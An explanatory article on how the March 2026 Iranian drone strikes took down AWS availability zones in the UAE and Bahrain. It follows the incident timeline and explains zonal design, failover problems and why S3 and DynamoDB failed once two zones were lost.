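# Amazon Web Services outages and recovery in the UAE and Bahrain after the March 2026 Iranian strikes

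## Cloud regions, availability zones and the strikes on the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, rents out servers, storage and databases in its own data centres to companies, universities and government departments. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS divides its data centres in each country into three groups, called availability zones. Two of the three zones in the UAE went down within a day. In Bahrain, one zone went down in March, and all three were unavailable in April. On 15 September 2026 AWS said on its Health Dashboard, the public page where it reports outages, that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones.

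Most customers had moved their systems elsewhere by then, according to AWS. But the company had long advised that most customers could get the reliability they needed by spreading a system across several availability zones in one region. AWS had not written that advice with military attacks in mind, and the strikes raise the question of whether such a design can protect customers from one.

### Regions, zones and what runs in them

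A region is a geographic cluster of data centres that AWS runs largely independently of its other regions. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* gives a total of 39 regions worldwide, each with at least three availability zones. Customers choose which region to use. A clinic in Dubai, for example, might put its appointment system in the UAE region so that patient records stay in the country.

An availability zone (or zone) is one or more data centres with power, cooling and networking separate from the region's other zones. If a clinic runs one server in each of two zones, it should still have a working server when one zone loses power. AWS does not usually disclose how many data centres are in each zone, so a report that a zone is down does not show how many buildings are damaged.

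Some AWS resources are zonal, meaning that each exists in a single zone. They include virtual servers (EC2) and the virtual disks attached to them (EBS). According to AWS's *Zonal services*, such services operate and fail independently in each zone. If the clinic has only one server and its zone loses power, the server stays off until the power returns or the clinic starts a replacement elsewhere.

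AWS itself spreads other services across a region's zones. AWS's *Regional services* gives the file storage service S3 and the database DynamoDB as examples. The customer uses one address for the whole region and never picks a zone. The clinic could upload an X-ray image to S3 once, and AWS would store it in several zones. Problems with S3 or DynamoDB affect many other AWS services that depend on them.

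AWS also separates the systems that run a resource from the control plane, which creates, changes and moves it. The clinic's server can keep running without the control plane, but launching a second server requires it. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, a launch involves finding a physical machine with room, connecting it to the network, preparing a disk and generating security credentials. This complexity makes a control plane more likely to fail than the servers and disks it manages. Customers also tend to need it most in an emergency, when many of them are trying to replace lost servers at once.

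For this reason AWS recommends paying for spare servers in advance. In its worked example, a customer needs six servers to handle its traffic. Two in each of three zones would be enough on a normal day, but the loss of a zone would leave only four. With three in each zone, the customer runs nine servers, 50% more than it needs, and can lose a zone and still have six without using the control plane. If a second zone also fails, three servers remain, half of what the customer needs.

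### Backups, replication and recovery targets

A customer can replace a lost server with an identical one but can recover lost data only from a copy. A backup is a separate copy kept for this purpose, such as a nightly export of the clinic's database to a region in Europe.

A snapshot is a backup of a virtual disk as it stood at one moment. If the clinic takes a snapshot at midnight and the disk fails at noon, it can create a new disk with the midnight contents. According to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshots*, customers must take snapshots themselves or set up a schedule, but AWS then copies each one to all the zones in the region, so the customer can restore it in any of them. AWS's *DR for cloud-native workloads* ("DR" stands for disaster recovery) notes that a snapshot stays in its region unless the customer copies it to another. If the clinic takes a snapshot every night but never copies one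 to another region, it is protected against losing a zone but not against losing the whole region.

Replication means keeping a second copy up to date as the data change. Synchronous replication confirms a change only when both copies have it, while asynchronous replication updates the second copy a little later. Zones in one region are close enough together for synchronous replication. Between regions, distance would slow every synchronous change, so customers commonly accept asynchronous replication. AWS warns that these customers may lose data or find inconsistencies during failover, which means moving work from a failed site to a working one. If the clinic's region fails seconds after a receptionist enters a booking, that booking may be missing from the copy in the other region.

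Two targets describe how good a recovery plan has to be, and AWS's *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)* defines both:

- The recovery point objective is the maximum acceptable time since the last usable copy of the data. If the clinic backs up every midnight, it must be willing to lose up to 24 hours of bookings.
- The recovery time objective is the maximum acceptable delay between the interruption of a service and its return. If the clinic can work on paper for four hours, its recovery time objective is four hours.

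Customers set these targets, and tighter ones cost more. Options range from storing backups and building new servers after a disaster, which is cheap, to running the whole system in two places all the time, which is expensive. AWS accepts that having no disaster recovery plan can be reasonable for some less critical systems.

### What AWS promises, and what it leaves to the customer

Zones in a region are many kilometres apart, but all lie within 100 km (60 miles) of each other. AWS's *Availability Zones* explains that they should be far enough apart that one event does not disable two of them, but close enough for synchronous replication with delays of a few milliseconds. They do not share generators or cooling equipment, and AWS designs them to draw on independent power substations. AWS also updates its software in different zones at different times, so that a faulty update does not reach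 all of them at once.

The same document lists the events that should not affect two zones together: failures of mains power, water supply or fibre-optic cables, and earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The list does not include war or any other deliberate attack. Separating the zones protects against the listed hazards because a flood or fire is usually local, but it offers less protection against an enemy who can choose several targets.

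AWS makes a more precise promise for S3. Its *Data protection in Amazon S3* states that the main storage classes keep every object (a stored file) on multiple devices across at least three zones, and that AWS designs them to preserve data through the loss of one entire zone. One class, S3 One Zone-IA, keeps data in a single zone. AWS designs standard storage for 99.999999999% durability a year. At that rate, a customer with ten million objects would lose one every 10,000 years on average. But in a region with three zones, the loss of two is outside what AWS says it designed S3 to survive.

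AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model for Resiliency* divides the remaining work between AWS and its customers. AWS looks after the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services, and promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep them available. With virtual servers, the customer handles almost everything else, including placing servers in more than one zone and arranging for failed ones to be replaced. With S3 and DynamoDB, AWS also runs the operating systems and the platform, but the customer is still responsible for backups, versioning (keeping older versions of a file) and replication to other places. Customers also have to test their recovery plans.

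AWS believes that most customers can meet their resilience goals in a single region. Its documentation says that using two is difficult because all the parts of a system that depend on each other have to move together, and staff have to practise the move, which takes a lot of time and money. AWS's *Disaster recovery is different in the cloud* tells customers to consider several regions if they face a disaster that could destroy data centres a significant distance apart. It also describes a cheaper option, in which the customer runs the system in one region and sends backups to another. So AWS had warned that a whole region could fail, although it wrote of "natural and technical disasters" and did not mention war.

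The advice is weakest for customers who must by law keep their data in one country. If that country has only one AWS region, as the UAE and Bahrain each did, the same document suggests treating the region's zones as the separate locations that a recovery plan needs. Those customers then depend entirely on the zones not failing together.

### The two Gulf regions

AWS opened its Bahrain region, its first in the Middle East, on 29 July 2019 with three zones (AWS, 2019). Two years later Amazon announced a second region, also with three zones, in the UAE. All Things Distributed's *Continuing our investment in the Middle East* (2021), a post on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, presented it partly as a service for customers who had to store data inside the country. Amazon planned to open the region in the first half of 2022. All Things Distributed's *Scaling globally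 with the new AWS Middle East (UAE) Region* (2022) announced its launch that August. AWS did not reveal where in the country the data centres were, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS launches UAE cloud region*.

AWS expanded into the Middle East as part of a wider rush by cloud companies. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, writes that the Middle East had a single cloud data centre in 2018, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba and located in Dubai. By March 2026 cloud companies had opened 18 new cloud regions there.

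The war damaged both AWS regions in less than a day, even though Abu Dhabi and Manama, the capitals of the UAE and Bahrain, are roughly 430 km apart. That is more than four times the greatest distance AWS allows between zones of one region, and it is ample protection against a flood or a failed power grid. A company in the UAE that kept its backups in Bahrain would have followed the advice to use a second region, and both copies would still have been in danger.

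AWS identifies each zone by a code. In the UAE, mec1-az2 failed first, followed by mec1-az3. The third zone, mec1-az1, kept running in March. In Bahrain, mes1-az2 failed first.

### The war and the first strikes

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran from the air. Iran responded by attacking Gulf states with missiles and drones. The strikes on Iran were still going on when AWS explained what had happened to its data centres. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report of 3 March, included a photograph of smoke over Tehran after a US-Israeli strike that day.

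AWS said that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Corps said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. If that claim is true, the data centres were deliberately targeted. In its posts, AWS blames drone strikes and "the ongoing conflict" and does not discuss motive. Chan notes that data centres' guards, fences, cameras and alarms are there to stop intruders and cannot stop a missile.

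The UAE region lost two zones one after the other, and customers had most of a day between the failures in which to act. The first zone had been without power for more than 17 hours when AWS reported new problems in the UAE on the morning of 2 March, which turned out to be the loss of the second zone. AWS had first reported trouble in Bahrain three minutes earlier. Christian's description of the strikes as simultaneous is therefore only partly right.

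The later dates are less certain. On 3 March AWS stopped posting public updates about both regions and began to notify affected customers privately. It did not post publicly again until 30 April, so the dashboard has no entries from the weeks when the rest of the Bahrain region failed. Amazon confirmed in an undated statement that the conflict had disrupted the Bahrain region. BTW Media's *AWS Bahrain Cloud Disrupted After Drone Activity* dates this confirmation to 24 March. AWS has given only a month, April, for the loss of a second Bahrain zone.

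| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, about 12:30 UTC (16:30 in the UAE) | Objects strike the first UAE zone |
| 2 March, 05:56 UTC (08:56 in Bahrain) | AWS reports errors in the first Bahrain zone |
| 2 March, 05:59 UTC (09:59 in the UAE) | AWS reports further problems in the UAE, and at 06:46 UTC confirms that a power failure has hit the second zone |
| 24 March | Amazon confirms a new disruption in Bahrain |
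| April | A second Bahrain zone fails and the region becomes unavailable |
| 30 April | AWS announces that Bahrain is unavailable and that the UAE region cannot reliably support customers' applications |
| 15 September | AWS announces that it cannot restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone |

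## Fire and power cut at the first UAE site, 1 March

The US-Israeli air campaign began on Saturday 28 February with strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated by firing two cruise missiles, 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones at the UAE, according to a UAE military count reported in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The attack reached the first UAE zone, mec1-az2, on the afternoon of Sunday 1 March.

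Over the next 17 hours AWS published ten short posts about the incident, which are preserved in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a monitoring service's copy of the AWS dashboard. In the first, at 12:51 UTC (16:51 in the UAE), AWS said only that it was investigating issues in the region. At 13:19 UTC (17:19) it blamed a "localized power issue" in a single zone. It did not mention a fire until 17:41 UTC (21:41), about five hours after the strike.

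AWS has given two conflicting times for the start of the incident. Its 17:41 post put the strike at around 4:30 AM Pacific time (12:30 UTC, 16:30 in the UAE). The next day, AWS wrote that the zone had lost power at about 4:00 AM Pacific, although by its own account the fire department cut the power after the strike. The 4:30 time fits better with Snowflake's *AWS* (2026), an incident notice from a data analysis company that operates in the UAE region, which gives 12:25 UTC as the start. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) and Confluent's *Elevated Error Rates in AWS me-central-1 region* (2026) both give 12:51 UTC, the minute of AWS's first post, so these two companies may have taken the time from AWS.

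### Why the generators did not help

AWS wrote that "objects" had hit the data centre and caused sparks and a fire. To fight it, firefighters cut off both the building's power supply and its generators. At 17:41 UTC, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

Backup generators are meant for grid failures that leave the building sound. Batteries usually power the servers for a few minutes until the generators start, and the data centre then runs on its own fuel. During a fire, live cables endanger firefighters spraying water, whether the current comes from the grid or a generator. AWS was not allowed to use its generators, although it did not report that they had burned or broken down, and they may have been in working order all evening.

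Even after receiving permission, AWS wrote, it would have to restore power and connectivity safely, and reconnecting the zone would take several hours. At 14:09 UTC (18:09), it expected recovery to be "multiple hours away". At 22:28 UTC (02:28 on 2 March), it still expected the return of power to take several hours. Two hours later, it said it had no estimate.

AWS did not at first say what the objects were. When Reuters asked whether the incident was connected to the Iranian strikes, AWS would neither confirm nor deny it (Dey and Rajan, 2026, *Amazon's cloud unit reports fire after objects hit UAE data center*). CRN asked a similar question for *'Objects' Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* and got no reply before publication. AWS first mentioned drones at 00:19 UTC on 3 March (04:19 in the UAE), nearly 36 hours after its first report of trouble, as The Stack pointed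 out.

Customers deciding where to move had to judge whether AWS's other buildings were also in danger, and AWS's advice gave them little help. In the first hours it recommended the region's other zones. From 15:09 UTC (19:09) it mentioned other regions as an alternative, and at 20:14 UTC (00:14 on 2 March) it suggested that customers consider them if they could. At 02:01 UTC on 2 March (06:01) it was again offering other zones or other regions "where applicable". Snowflake had already recommended at 14:07 UTC on 1 March (18:07) that affected customers who replicated their data start their failover procedures, more than 16 hours before AWS confirmed at 06:46 UTC on 2 March (10:46) that a second zone was affected.

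### Physical damage at the UAE sites

In its post of 3 March, AWS wrote that the strikes in the UAE and Bahrain had caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that firefighting had also caused water damage in some cases. It did not say which site had suffered which damage, and it has published no inventory of its losses. According to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*, AWS also did not reveal the sites' exact locations or the scale of the damage.

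The only detailed figures come from an internal Amazon document that Business Insider reviewed. JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes* reprints the Business Insider story. The document covers sites coded DXB60, DXB61 and DXB62. Business Insider takes DXB to stand for Dubai, whose main airport has that code.

DXB62 had the worst damage, with a "direct impact" and "major structural damage". Water inside reached 3 to 4 cm before falling to less than 1 cm. Fourteen racks of EC2 servers and five other racks were offline (a rack is a cabinet that holds servers and related equipment). The air handling units that control the temperature had stopped because they had no power, and some also had mechanical faults. Servers give off a lot of heat, so even with permission AWS could not safely have restarted the whole building until it had repaired the cooling.

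Nineteen racks is a small number for a data centre and probably not the full loss, because every rack in a building without power is offline. The document's figure may cover only the racks that the impact or the water disabled, but Business Insider does not explain it. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* repeats Business Insider's account without adding a second source.

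The damage at DXB61 seems to have been lighter. The site shut down on the Sunday, after an "indirect impact". Someone put out a small fire, and nobody could enter without government approval. DXB60 lost only its WiFi.

Business Insider does not match these codes to AWS's zones. DXB61 looks more like the site in AWS's account of 1 March, since it had a fire, closed that day and needed official permission for entry. But AWS said publicly that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, and the internal document lists only one direct impact. The public evidence does not show whether AWS later counted the hit on DXB61 as direct or whether the fire it described on 1 March was at DXB62.

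Amazon evacuated staff from at least one site. DefenseScoop, a US defence technology publication, asked whether the strikes had hurt or killed anyone on the ground, and an AWS spokesperson did not directly answer.

### What stopped working

Everything that existed only in the first zone stopped when the power went off. AWS listed virtual servers (EC2), virtual disks (EBS) and database servers among the resources customers could no longer reach. At 15:09 UTC (19:09) it advised customers who needed to recover immediately to restore their disks from snapshots, or launch replacements in another zone or region.

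Following that advice could mean losing recent data. Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples kept its appointment system on one server in this zone and took a snapshot every midnight. The strike came at 16:30, so restoring the snapshot meant losing 16 and a half hours of bookings. If the clinic waited for the power to return, it might get the original disk back with every booking on it, and AWS was saying that recovery was several hours away. Waiting was a reasonable choice that evening, but in September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in this zone, as Haranas reported.

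Services that AWS runs across several zones were disrupted for less time. Some of their requests still went to the zone without power and failed, so AWS redirected traffic to the other two zones. By 15:09 UTC, a little over two and a half hours after the strike, it had done this for most services and they were recovering. IsDown's copy of the dashboard from that afternoon lists more than 40 affected services, but not all of them were seriously disrupted. The list includes S3, which AWS later said had continued to operate normally while only this zone was off.

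At 13:19 UTC AWS told customers that new servers launched in the remaining zones should start successfully, but by 16:59 UTC (20:59) demand there had grown so much that customers might have to wait longer than usual or retry their requests. For some instance types (models of virtual server with set amounts of memory and processing power), AWS suggested choosing a different one. If the three zones had carried equal loads, as in AWS's six-server example, each of the other two would have needed 50% more capacity to replace the lost one. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology at the University of Notre Dame, warned in Fortune (2026) that losing several data centres in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

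Customers who had paid in advance for spare servers in another zone avoided this queue, but some then ran into a fault in the network controls.

### A spare server that nobody could reach

Customers manage their AWS networks by sending API calls, which are requests from one program to another. Several of these calls failed for some customers in the UAE region, even when the servers they wanted to use were in healthy zones. AWS first mentioned errors with network calls at 16:59 UTC and named four of the affected calls at 20:14 UTC.

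Two of the affected calls list parts of a customer's network. DescribeNetworkInterfaces lists virtual network cards, and DescribeRouteTable, as AWS wrote it, lists the tables that direct traffic. AWS expected these calls to fail until the zone came back if a customer asked for everything at once, and told customers to name the zone, server or network card they wanted. AWS did not explain the fault, but a request for everything in the region would include items in the failed zone, while a narrower one could leave them out. Narrowing a request is easy for someone typing commands, but a company whose recovery software starts by listing its whole network would have to rewrite that software during the outage. AWS got such calls working better sooner than it had predicted, and reported signs of recovery at 22:28 UTC, while the zone still had no power.

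The other two calls concerned Elastic IPs, which are public internet addresses that a customer reserves from AWS and can move between servers. AllocateAddress reserves a new address, and AssociateAddress attaches an address to a server. A customer may also need to detach an address from its current server.

Suppose the clinic had prepared better, with a main server in the first zone, a spare in a second, and an up-to-date copy of the database on each. Patients' phones connect to one Elastic IP address, which is assigned to the main server. When the fire department cuts the power, the spare is still running and has all the bookings, but patients can't reach it because the address still points to the main server.

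The clinic plans to move the address, which normally takes one command. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the instructions AWS gave customers in Bahrain the next day. The customer attaches the address to the new server with the option "--allow-reassociation", which lets AWS take it from the old one. That command could fail in the UAE on the evening of 1 March.

The clinic could also reserve a new address for the spare. At first AWS was limiting the number of AllocateAddress requests it accepted, so the clinic might have had to try several times. Even with a new address in hand, it would still have needed AssociateAddress to attach it. AWS repaired the steps one at a time:

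| AWS's post (UTC) | Time in the UAE | Reserving a new address | Attaching an address to a healthy server | Detaching an address from a dead server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 20:14 | 2 March, 00:14 | Some requests fail; AWS advises retrying | Errors for some customers | Not mentioned |
| 1 March, 22:28 | 2 March, 02:28 | Recovering | Errors continue | Not possible |
| 2 March, 00:26 | 2 March, 04:26 | Working | Mostly recovered | AWS expects a fix in about an hour |
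| 2 March, 02:01 | 2 March, 06:01 | Working | Working | Working |

From about 00:26 UTC, the clinic could give its spare server a new address. It would then have to change its DNS record, the public entry that links a web name to an address, to direct patients there. Any partner whose firewall accepted only the old address, such as a laboratory sending test results, would also have to change its settings. From about 02:01 UTC, 13 and a half hours after the strike, the clinic could instead move the original address to the spare server without anyone else having to change their settings.

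The clinic had followed AWS's advice not to rely on the control plane for its server, but it still needed the control plane to move its address. A load balancer already running across several zones would have avoided this problem. It receives requests at one point and passes them to whichever servers are working, so the clinic would have had no address to move. However, AWS listed its load balancing service among those affected that afternoon, without saying how badly.

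### Were customers with several zones unaffected?

At 17:41 UTC, AWS wrote that customers "running their applications redundantly across the AZs are not impacted by this event" (AZs are availability zones). It had reported errors in network calls 42 minutes earlier, and its 20:14 UTC post showed that those errors could affect resources in healthy zones. The clinic with a spare server was running its application redundantly in the ordinary sense, but patients could not reach the application.

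Several companies that run online services for other businesses in the UAE region published their own incident notices, and some of these support AWS's account. Grafana, whose software displays measurements from computer systems, opened its notice of an outage in the region only at 06:43 UTC (10:43 UAE time) on 2 March, after the trouble in the second zone had begun (*Complete outage in prod-me-central-1*, 2026). The database company ClickHouse reported a full outage when two of the three zones were gone and its clusters had lost their quorum. A cluster is a group of servers that work together, and its quorum is the minimum number, usually a majority, that must agree before the cluster accepts a change. A cluster with one server in each of three zones still has a majority after losing one zone. ClickHouse did write that the situation had "further deteriorated", so it had noticed some trouble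 before the full outage.

Other databases kept running but became hard to manage. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) warned at 13:48 UTC on 1 March (17:48) that customers might face delays in creating, enlarging or changing clusters. About an hour later it added that some of the servers behind those clusters might have been temporarily unavailable. Pulsetic's *CockroachDB Status · History · Incident #2298* (2026) preserves similar notices from CockroachDB's maker, Cockroach Labs. At 15:11 UTC (19:11) the company warned that operations on clusters might be slow or fail. It reported the clusters themselves as unavailable only the next morning, with two zones out. AWS's repairs also took longer to reach Cockroach Labs than AWS's posts might have led customers to expect. At 01:51 UTC on 2 March (05:51), almost an hour and a half after AWS had described significant signs of recovery,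 Cockroach Labs' teams tested the service and were still having problems.

The outage at Kong, which sells software for managing traffic between programs, matched the timing of AWS's network faults quite closely. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reported server errors at 13:08 UTC on 1 March (17:08) and a recovery of most services by 18:41 UTC (22:41). Errors rose again at 20:07 UTC (00:07 on 2 March), seven minutes before AWS published its list of failing network calls. Many services were recovering by 01:54 UTC (05:54), as AWS was finishing its repairs. The timing suggests a link, but Kong did not name the failing calls as the cause. Kong said that its data planes, the parts that carry customers' traffic, were unaffected.

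Confluent, which runs a data-streaming service, had errors for more than eight hours. It traced them to the first UAE zone and resolved them at 21:15 UTC (01:15 on 2 March), while AssociateAddress was still failing for some AWS customers. Neither Confluent nor Kong described how it had spread its servers over the zones, so their problems do not by themselves disprove AWS's statement. The messaging company EMQX is a better test because it had built its service to run across several zones, yet it still posted a notice of disruption at 14:21 UTC (18:21), which IsDown (2026) preserves.

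AWS's statement was therefore too broad. It was fair for applications that already had working servers and current data in the other zones and a working route for users to reach them, but not for customers who had to change something to complete their failover, because those changes failed for much of the night.

At 02:47 UTC on 2 March (06:47 in the UAE), Cockroach Labs was still checking AWS's repairs and expected to continue the next day. Confluent began to see new errors in the UAE and Bahrain at about 05:00 UTC (*Elevated error rates in AWS me-south-1 and me-central-1 regions*, 2026), and AWS reported further trouble in the UAE at 05:59 UTC (09:59). If the clinic had waited for AWS's repair before moving its address, it had been back online for less than four hours. If its spare server was in mec1-az3, the clinic was about to lose that server as well.

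## Loss of the second UAE zone and partial repair by software, 2 to 3 March

At 05:59 UTC on Monday 2 March (09:59 in the UAE), AWS said it was investigating more connectivity problems in the UAE region. At 06:46 UTC (10:46) it confirmed that a "localized power issue" had hit mec1-az3, the second zone to fail. Confluent's errors from about 05:00 UTC (09:00) suggest that the zone failed up to an hour before AWS first posted. Snowflake had noticed early signs of recovery in the region before AWS confirmed the power issue.

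From that morning, customers could not start new virtual servers anywhere in the region. AWS wrote that servers already running in the third zone, mec1-az1, should not be affected, but requests to create or change servers in that zone were failing. Those failures may be why Confluent listed mec1-az1 among the disrupted zones.

If the clinic from the earlier examples had its spare server in mec1-az3, it now had no working server and could not start one in any AWS zone in the country. If the spare was in mec1-az1, the clinic could still take bookings, but on a single server that it could not replace if it crashed. The day before, AWS had told customers with dead servers to restore their disks from snapshots in another zone. On Monday morning that advice no longer worked, because customers could not start new servers to attach the restored disks to.

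At 08:52 UTC (12:52), AWS recommended that customers fail over and back up critical data to another region, in a post preserved in Pingoru's *Service disruption* (2026). By then S3 and DynamoDB, where many customers keep such data, were already failing. S3 had worked normally for about 17 hours while only the first zone was down, so customers could have copied their files out then, but none of AWS's public posts from that period advised them to do so.

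AWS also kept lengthening its estimated recovery time. At 06:46 UTC it expected recovery to be "multiple hours away", and at 08:52 UTC "many hours". By 14:22 UTC (18:22) it expected at least a day, because it had to repair the buildings and their cooling and power systems, work with local authorities and make sure the sites were safe for staff.

### S3 with one zone down, then two

At 10:53 UTC (14:53) AWS published an explanation, preserved by IsDown, of what had happened to S3. When the first zone lost power, S3 "continued to operate normally". Errors increased as the second zone failed, and with both zones down, customers saw high failure rates for uploads and downloads. This matched S3's design, which allows for the loss of one zone but not two.

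A simplified example, which does not describe how S3 works, shows why losing the second zone did so much more harm than losing the first. Suppose a database keeps three copies of each of the clinic's appointments, one in each zone, and a read or write succeeds only if at least two copies take part.

A patient moves an appointment from 9:00 to 11:00. The new time reaches the copies in zones A and B, but a network fault stops it from reaching zone C, where the copy still shows 9:00. The change succeeds because two copies have recorded it. When a receptionist later looks up the appointment, the database reads two of the three copies. At least one of them must show 11:00, because two copies written plus two copies read is more than the three that exist. A timestamp on each entry identifies the newer one.

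| Zones working | Copies within reach | Copies needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Reads and writes succeed |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Reads and writes succeed, with nothing to spare |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Reads and writes fail |

In the last row, one complete copy of the clinic's appointments may still be intact on a working disk. The database returns an error because it cannot verify that the copy is up to date. If only zone C is left, its copy shows 9:00, with no record that the appointment was moved. Zones A and B might also be running but cut off from zone C by a network fault. If both sides then kept accepting bookings, they could give the same slot to different patients.

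Adding more copies in the same three zones would not solve this. A system that needs a majority of its copies can survive the loss of any one zone only if no zone holds a majority. If two zones fail, the remaining zone therefore lacks a majority and the system stops. If five copies are split two, two and one, losing any one zone leaves at least three copies, which is a majority, but losing any two leaves at most two.

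DynamoDB's published design is close to the illustration. *Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) describes how AWS divides each table into partitions and keeps three replicas (copies) of each partition in different zones. A partition can accept writes only while at least two of its replicas are healthy. One replica, the leader, handles all writes and all reads that must be up to date. A 2025 blog post by Brooker, an AWS engineer, still describes groups of servers in several zones that use Paxos, a method by which computers agree on a result even when some of them fail.

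Any DynamoDB replica can also serve a weaker kind of read, for which the customer accepts that the result may be slightly out of date. A single surviving replica could in principle have kept serving these reads. This might be one reason AWS reported "significant error rates" for DynamoDB on 2 March rather than a complete outage, but AWS did not give a breakdown of the errors.

*Dive deep on Amazon S3* (Therrien and Markle, 2023) explains that S3 puts an uploaded file's name in an index and its contents in a separate storage system. In a later talk with fellow S3 engineer James Bornholt, Seth Markle said that the index keeps its entries on servers in separate zones, and that reads and writes have to reach a majority of those servers (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). He did not say how many servers there are. Every upload, download, deletion or listing of files uses the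 index, so being unable to reach a majority of its servers would disrupt all of these operations at once.

### Files cut into coded fragments

S3 stores each file's contents as fragments, not as three complete copies. Andy Warfield of AWS said in dbt Labs' interview *How Amazon S3 works (w/ Andy Warfield)* that S3 uses erasure coding and stores the resulting pieces in different zones. Erasure coding cuts a file into fragments and calculates extra ones, so that a computer can rebuild the file without having all of them.

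For example, suppose a file contains two numbers, 7 and 5. The system stores the 7 in zone A, the 5 in zone B and their sum, 12, in zone C. If zone A fails, the system subtracts 5 from 12 to recover the 7. If zones A and B both fail, only the 12 is left, and the original numbers can't be recovered because other pairs, such as 8 and 4, also add up to 12. In exchange, the system stores only one and a half times the original data, compared with three times for three full copies.

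A more realistic example uses nine fragments, any five of which can rebuild the file. Suppose the clinic uploads a 100 MB scan. The system cuts it into five 20 MB fragments and calculates four more of the same size, for a total of 180 MB. It puts three fragments in each zone.

| Zones working | Fragments within reach | Fragments needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 5 | Readable, with four to spare |
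| 2 | 6 | 5 | Readable, with one to spare |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Unreadable |

The spare fragment in the second row is useful because disks fail routinely. A scheme that needed six fragments out of nine would use less space, but if a zone were lost, a single failed disk could make a file unreadable.

2 Minute Streaming's *how AWS S3 serves 1 petabyte per second* attributes this five-of-nine scheme to the S3 team. Others dispute the numbers, and S3 may use several schemes. Whatever the exact numbers, if one zone holds fewer fragments than a file needs, losing the other two makes the file unreadable. For any single zone to be enough, the system in the example would have to store five fragments in every zone, which would take 300 MB, as much as three full copies.

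The last zone still holds every appointment, because each zone kept a full copy. Engineers could make the appointments available again by changing the rule, at the risk of showing some old entries. The scan was stored as fragments, and the last zone holds only 60 MB of its 100 MB. A software update cannot supply the other 40 MB, so someone has to recover at least two more fragments from disks in the damaged zones.

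Bornholt described how failures spread in S3, from a disk to a server to a rack, and said, "The worst case for us is that the entire availability zone fails". Cloud Security Alliance's *Amazon AWS* (2010) quotes Amazon as saying that S3 could "sustain the concurrent loss of data in two separate storage facilities". This was not a promise to survive the loss of two zones, because a facility is a building and a zone can contain several.

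### More than 90 affected services

AWS's list of affected services grew after the second zone failed. It had more than 40 entries on the first afternoon. 404 Media later counted around 60 services down, and IsDown's list for the whole incident has more than 90. Not all of them stopped working; AWS graded them as "disrupted", "degraded" or "impacted", according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026).

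| Purpose | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Running programs | EC2, Lambda, Fargate, Elastic Kubernetes Service |
| Storing data | S3, DynamoDB, RDS, Elastic File System, Redshift |
| Connecting networks | Elastic Load Balancing, Direct Connect, Site-to-Site VPN |
| Security and access | Sign-In, Key Management Service, Secrets Manager |
| Monitoring | CloudWatch, CloudTrail, GuardDuty |
| Backing up and moving systems | AWS Backup, Elastic Disaster Recovery, DataSync, Application Migration Service |

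The problem in the last row was especially awkward for customers because it affected some of the tools they needed to leave the region, which AWS was telling them to do. At 21:36 UTC (01:36 on 3 March), AWS wrote that it was working to restore the tools for backing up and moving data.

Many of the services on the list were failing because they use other AWS services. AWS named four that depended mainly on S3 and DynamoDB:

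- Lambda runs a customer's program whenever some event calls for it, so the customer does not have to keep a server running.
- Kinesis carries continuous streams of data, such as readings from sensors.
- CloudWatch collects measurements and logs, and raises alarms when something goes wrong.
- RDS runs conventional databases for customers.

AWS did not explain what each of the four needed from S3 or DynamoDB, but Elhemali and colleagues had already written that AWS built Lambda on DynamoDB. Suppose the clinic uses a Lambda program to text patients a reminder the day before an appointment. Even if mec1-az1 has plenty of working computers to run the program, Lambda may be unable to start it without access to its own records in DynamoDB. This is true even if the clinic has never used DynamoDB itself.

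The CloudWatch problems made it harder for customers to see what else had failed. A company that relied on CloudWatch alarms might have received none, or been unable to check whether its servers in the third zone were handling the extra load.

DynamoDB uses S3. It keeps a log of every change to a table and, according to Elhemali and colleagues, regularly moves older parts of these logs into S3. It also stores customers' table backups there. A customer with a damaged table and a backup in the same region would therefore have needed S3 to work before it could restore the table. DynamoDB's global tables option copies data between regions, so customers who had used it with a region outside the UAE had another copy there.

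### AWS's statement on the drone strikes

At 00:19 UTC on 3 March (04:19 in the UAE), AWS posted its statement on the two direct hits in the UAE and the nearby strike in Bahrain. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that this was the first time AWS had publicly said drones were responsible. AWS expected the recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved".

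AWS did not say when the second strike in the UAE happened or which zone it hit. The strikes hit two facilities and affected two zones, which suggests one strike on each zone, but AWS has not confirmed this.

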